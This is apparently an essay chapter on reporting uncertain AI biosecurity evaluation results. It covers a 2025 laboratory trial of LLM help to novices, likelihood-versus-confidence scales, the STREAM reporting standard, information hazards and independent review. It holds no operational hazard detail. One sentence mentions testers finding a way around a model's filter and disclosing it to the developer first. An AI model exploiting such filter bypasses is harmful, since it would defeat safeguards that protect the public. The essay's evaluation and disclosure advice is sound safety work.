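The 2025 laboratory trial is a useful example of how people read a doubtful result, because its numbers are public and its organisers at Active Site asked readers for "a nuanced interpretation". They reported in their summary that LLMs gave novices no statistically significant advantage on the core tasks, which gave them some confidence that there was no large effect. They also reported a positive trend, with the LLM group ahead at 16 of the 17 steps they counted. Both statements are accurate, but a journalist with room for only one has to choose between opposite impressions.

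The summary also gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the uplift of the average novice, much narrower than the interval for the main measure. This range presumably comes from the statistical model that pooled several tasks, but it appears right after the completion rates of 5% and 7%, so many readers will think it describes those. They would then believe that the trial's main measure had ruled out a large fall in novices' success, when it had not.

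In May 2026, Hindustan Times covered the trial in an article titled *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, with the subheading "Leading models are getting better at designing pathogens". Someone who read only the title and subheading would not guess that chatbots failed to help in the trial. The article's text is careful. It gives the number of people who succeeded in each group, notes that people with more training might gain more, and says that newer models had come out before the results did.

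The article's statement that the models "provided no significant uplift" is easy to misread. Readers who have never taken a statistics course may not know that "significant" has a technical meaning here, and may take it to mean "important". The trial could not exclude a doubling of novices' success, which most people would call important.

Two of the trial's senior authors emphasised different things in the same article. Joe Torres said the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Luca Righetti said we should not dismiss the fact that some novices had managed to make a virus. The two statements are compatible, because Torres was talking about what the LLMs added and Righetti about what novices can do. Five of the nine people who completed the core tasks had no LLM, so Righetti's point is a reason to worry about novices in general, and a reader who took it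 as evidence about chatbots would have misunderstood it.

Specialists disagreed about what explained the result, and some worried that the public would take "little help to novices" to mean "little risk". That worry seems reasonable given how people read the IPCC's far simpler statements, but nobody appears to have surveyed the public about the trial.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from the forecasters who estimated the risk of a large outbreak before and after learning the result. Most lowered their estimates or kept them the same, but nine raised theirs. Those nine may have had good reasons, such as surprise at how well the LLM group did on cell culture, or they may have changed their minds about something else in the three months between estimates. But if specialists given the same numbers can revise their estimates in opposite directions, we should expect at least as much disagreement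 among people who see only a headline.

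## Reporting an unproven capability

If specialists can read the same trial in opposite directions, no wording will prevent every misreading. But many misreadings come from gaps that readers fill with guesses. A writer can close most of them by stating the claim tested, how likely it is to be true, how good the evidence is, which model the evaluators tested and when, what they did not test, and what result would change their minds. A finding about an invented model might read like this:

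> We tested the claim that Model X at least doubles the chance that a biology graduate with no weapons experience completes three harmless laboratory tasks, compared with the internet alone. We think there is a 20% to 40% chance that the claim is true. Our evidence is two benchmarks and one planning trial with 24 people, and none of it comes from a laboratory. We tested the March 2026 version with its safeguards off. We did not test teams, purchasing, or projects longer than a week. A laboratory trial that ruled out a doubling would bring our estimate below 5%.

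Reporting an unproven capability adequately takes about a hundred words, so lack of space doesn't justify writing only "we cannot rule it out". Any decision about safeguards belongs in a separate paragraph. A company may sensibly add a filter when it thinks the chance of danger is 5%, and readers who see that decision beside the finding may take the filter as evidence that the danger is real.

### Likelihood and confidence

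*Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires American intelligence analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability that something is true or will happen. Confidence is how much the analyst trusts the basis for that probability, such as the quality of the sources. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

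An official who reads that a model has a 30% chance of doubling novices' success also needs to know whether the figure comes from a large laboratory trial or from two benchmarks. The 30% helps her decide whether to act now, and the quality of the evidence helps her judge how much the next study might change the figure. Similarly, you might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin you've tossed a thousand times and to one a stranger just handed you, but ten tosses could change your mind only about the stranger's coin.

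The rule has not ended the confusion. NIU (2024), a paper that the US government's National Intelligence University wrote in 2019, describes the problems. The 2007 version of the directive required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the term. Most agencies settled on "high", "moderate" and "low", but they disagreed about when to use each label, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Senior officials complained about sentences that mixed likelihood with confidence, which led to the ban in 2015.

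Likelihood and confidence are not fully independent either. NIU calls it nonsensical to say that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then admit to low confidence. That is right for an invasion, because weak evidence can't justify near-certainty about something so unusual. But if an event is rare enough, we can know little about the case and still be nearly sure that it won't happen. Someone who has never heard of a new chatbot can still say that it almost certainly won't cause an epidemic this month.

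The simplest way to avoid arguments about labels is to describe the evidence instead of grading it. "One planning trial with 24 people" is hardly longer than "low confidence", and readers are much less likely to disagree about what it means.

Analysts must also identify their assumptions, name developments that would change a judgement, and explain how a new judgement differs from the last one. AI developers would do well to explain such changes too. If a company's language becomes firmer from one model to the next, as Anthropic's did between Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, readers need to know whether the evidence changed or only the wording.

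### Words with fixed meanings

ODNI also assigns percentages to words such as "likely". *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) does the same for the IPCC, the climate panel, but its percentages differ from ODNI's.

| Probability | American intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | No term | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 3% | Almost no chance | Very unlikely |
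| 15% | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| 40% | Unlikely | About as likely as not |
| 60% | Likely | About as likely as not |
| 85% | Very likely | Likely |

Neither scale suits rare catastrophes. The intelligence scale starts at 1%, and the IPCC's lowest term covers everything below 1%. That term would describe both a 0.15% annual chance of a deadly epidemic and a 0.01% chance, although the first could justify 15 times as much spending on safeguards. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that readers may interpret the same term differently depending on how bad the outcome is. They prefer a numerical range when there is enough information to give one.

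When there isn't enough evidence to estimate a probability, IPCC authors describe the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they give only those ratings and don't assign a confidence level. They also aren't allowed to use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. By that rule, a company with no idea whether its model helps novices should say so instead of writing "50%".

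Reporting "limited evidence, low agreement" is honest, but it doesn't much help an official who has to decide this month. ODNI takes nearly the opposite position, that analysts should not avoid a difficult judgement to reduce the risk of being wrong. For urgent decisions ODNI's rule seems better, as long as the writer gives a wide enough range and says where it came from. An estimate of "between 5% and 60%, from the separate guesses of six specialists" is very uncertain, but the official can still check whether she would make the same decision at both ends.

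The guesses should be separate because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each person write down an estimate before discussion starts. If Sherman Kent's colleagues had done this in 1951, they would have learned before publication that "serious possibility" meant 20% to one of them and 80% to another.

Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the IPCC has not updated its system since 2010, despite criticism that authors apply it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are unclear. An AI evaluator who adopted the whole system would probably face the same problems. Numbers and a plain description of the evidence would serve most readers better.

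### What AI developers leave out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed rules for AI models. It is a standard for reporting benchmark results on chemical and biological risks. Its 28 criteria cover the threat the test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, the scores, the human comparison, and the conclusions. A report gets one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

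The criteria most relevant to an unproven claim concern what would count against it. Developers should say which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one of the standard's invented examples, science undergraduates score 60% on an easy test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert ability, while a higher score is only minor evidence of that ability. Developers should also say what combination of results would have changed their overall conclusion.

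A high STREAM score doesn't mean that a model is safe or that the tests were good, because a developer could earn full marks for clearly describing a useless test. The first version of STREAM also leaves out expert testing and trials with human participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* fills some of the gap for trials by asking researchers to specify the people, task, setting and AI system their finding applies to.

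Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. Seven criteria went unmet in all three. No developer included a sample question in its report, fully described how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or said what evidence would have overturned its conclusion.

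These omissions can change what a reader infers. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others. (On the virology test, the experts had answered a harder version than the model, so that comparison flatters Gemini.)

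OpenAI asked o3 and its predecessor o1 to pick a single correct answer to each question on the virology test, and reported that both scored 59%. When SecureBio asked them to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out later, but it could have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

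The grades have limits. All three reports came out before the standard existed. The graders had helped write the standard, although they invited the companies to dispute their judgements. Three reports from one spring also can't show how developers report now.

The most important omission is the conditions that would change a conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not say how it would combine the results. Reed and colleagues ask only for an indicative set of results, which a developer could later revise with an explanation. That seems a small request, and it would make it much harder for a company to decide what its tests meant after seeing the scores.

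### "We cannot rule out that the model helps novices"

The table improves this sentence in stages, using invented numbers. Each version keeps the improvements made before it.

| Version | What a reader can now infer |
|---|---|
| "We cannot rule out that the model helps novices." | The writer thinks the chance is above zero |
| "We cannot rule out that the model at least doubles a novice's chance of completing three harmless laboratory tasks, compared with the internet alone." | What "helps" means, and what kind of study could check it |
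| "We think there is a 10% to 50% chance that it does." | Whether a safeguard might be worth its cost |
| "Our six assessors' estimates span this range. They relied on benchmarks and a planning trial of the May 2026 version, and nobody has tested it in a laboratory." | The doubt comes from a missing test, not from conflicting laboratory results |
| "A laboratory trial that excluded a doubling would bring our estimate below 5%." | What evidence could justify removing the safeguard |

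The third version adds the most information, though a cautious company may like it least. People can compare a series of probabilities with what later studies find, whereas nobody can ever show that "we cannot rule it out" was wrong. The range should also show the assessors' disagreement. From their average of 30% alone, an official would not have known that one of them thought the danger as likely as not.

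The original phrase is still useful when a company's policy depends on ruling something out, as Anthropic's did for Opus 4. The company can write that its policy requires safeguards unless it can show the model is well below the threshold, that it could not show this, and that it estimates, say, a 20% chance that the model has crossed the threshold.

### "The study found no significant uplift"

This sentence could describe the 2025 laboratory trial. Changing it to "no statistically significant uplift" keeps some readers from taking it to mean "no important uplift", but they may still conclude that chatbots don't help.

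The counts are more informative: "Four of 77 novices with LLMs completed the core tasks, compared with five of 76 without." Readers can see that hardly anyone succeeded and that two or three people could have changed the result. Adding the interval shows which effects the trial excluded: "The result on these tasks is compatible with anything from a large fall in the success rate to a 2.6-fold rise." The trial therefore makes a fivefold uplift very unlikely but doesn't rule out a doubling.

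The last addition states the trial's scope, as in "The trial lasted eight weeks, used mid-2025 models, and did not test trained biologists." A reader who knows this is less likely to apply the result to a 2026 model or a disgruntled virologist. An editor with room for only one sentence could write, "Chatbots gave laboratory novices no large advantage in a 2025 trial, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of their success."

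Equivalence testing, with a limit set beforehand, would let researchers make the stronger claim that there was no important effect. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of an effect large enough to worry about. The trial's interval lies entirely below five, so with that limit its organisers could have reported that LLMs had no effect of concern. But that limit seems too high, because in Righetti's model a fivefold uplift for novices would nearly double the overall risk of a deadly epidemic. Anyone who reports "no uplift of concern" should therefore say how much uplift would have concerned them, and why.

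### "This system could cause mass casualties"

It isn't clear from this sentence who would do the killing, how many people would die, or whether "could" means that someone has tested the system. "A small group using this system could start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people" answers the first two questions. But many readers will still take "could" to mean that such an epidemic is fairly likely.

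The next step is to separate whether the system has the capability from what would follow if it did. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend this whenever one finding depends on another. Using Righetti's estimates, an evaluator could write: "If this system greatly improved science graduates' laboratory work and attack planning, we estimate that the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from about 0.15% to about 1%, with a range for the second figure of 0.15% to 13%." This wording shows that the added risk depends on a testable ability and that some risk exists without the system.

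The writer still has to say whether the system has that ability. If the evaluators think there is a one in ten chance that it does, they can add: "Allowing for that doubt, the system adds about 0.09 percentage points to the annual risk, or one extra epidemic every 1,100 years." This gives an official a number she can compare with the cost of a safeguard, though it sounds much less frightening than the original. The writer should also tell her that the number of people who would attempt an attack is largely guesswork.

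The same figures can alarm or reassure readers, depending on how the writer presents them. A 1% annual risk means a 99% chance of no such epidemic this year, but also an almost 10% chance of at least one within a decade. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. Stating the period is just as important.

### What to withhold

Evaluators can't publish everything they find. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific details, such as the blueprint of a bomb, are a *data hazard*. A general idea can be an *idea hazard*, and sometimes demonstrating that a weapon is possible is enough to create one. An *attention hazard* arises when someone points out which of many public facts would be most useful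 to an attacker.

The written plans from a planning trial are an obvious data hazard. Naming the step the model helped with most creates an attention hazard, even if the model only repeated textbook material. The general conclusion also carries some risk, because an attacker who reads that a model doubles novices' success learns which model to try.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends asking how much new information would help good and bad actors, then disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. By this test, the evaluator should usually publish the conclusion and withhold the details. A legislator can act on the number of participants, their success rates and the margin of error without seeing the transcripts, which would help an attacker far more than those figures would. If testers find a way around a filter, they can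 tell the developer first and publish the general finding once the developer has fixed the problem.

A partly redacted example can still be useful. McCaslin and colleagues black out the dangerous parts of a sample question but keep the structure of the task and the approximate length of the missing passages, so a specialist can judge how demanding the question is.

Evaluators can also avoid creating hazardous details. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* is about weaknesses in the tools that screen synthetic DNA orders. It recommends taking as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard, because a physical demonstration may spread more dangerous knowledge than a theoretical warning and could be a crime.

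Secrecy can also reveal information. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. If a developer published transcripts only from harmless models, attackers could tell which models were dangerous. Lewis and colleagues advise thinking about such hazards before the work begins. A developer can avoid this problem by deciding at that stage what it will withhold, whatever the results.

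Doubts about a claim are rarely dangerous to publish, but they are easily dropped from a public version, as happened with the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. A public summary should keep the range of estimates, the gaps in the evidence and any dissent, even if it has to leave out the test methods.

### Letting outsiders check private evidence

Under STREAM, a developer can withhold sensitive details without losing marks if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in its report. Reed and colleagues suggest this for the methods testers use to draw out a model's full abilities, because those methods could help attackers and may be commercially valuable.

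Reviewers can do more if they start before testing begins. Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI institutes to keep private registries, where researchers would file their plans and have their methods reviewed before collecting data. An institute could then confirm that a developer hadn't changed its criteria after seeing the results. A dated private record might also have helped Anthropic answer suspicions about its rewording of the CB-2 threshold.

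The value of a reviewer's approval depends on how often he rejects unsound findings. Suppose 70% of developers' risk findings are sound, and a reviewer approves 95% of the sound ones. If he also approves 20% of the unsound ones, his approval raises the probability that a finding is sound from 70% to about 92%. If he approves 90% of the unsound ones, the probability rises only to about 71%.

Reviewers should state what they examined, what they couldn't see, who paid them, and whether they were free to publish a disagreement. The scope of the review can matter as much as the reviewer's independence. METR and Redwood Research, for example, examined only one week of the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face case.

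Even with a good reviewer, secrecy prevents other readers from checking the claim. Outsiders often find mistakes the original team missed. The 2026 guidelines cite research that found significant coding errors in about a quarter of articles, in fields that require scientists to share their data and code. Private studies probably contain errors at least as often, and far fewer people can find them. Ho and Berg could question Anthropic's fivefold threshold only because Anthropic had published the control group's score.

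Secrecy also makes deliberate concealment easier. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. An AI developer could hide evidence that its model is dangerous in the same way, or use an impressive warning to hide how weak the evidence is.

Readers should give a claim less weight when they can't see the evidence, and even less when no outsider has seen it. The writer can help by adding a sentence such as "Nobody outside the company has reviewed these results."
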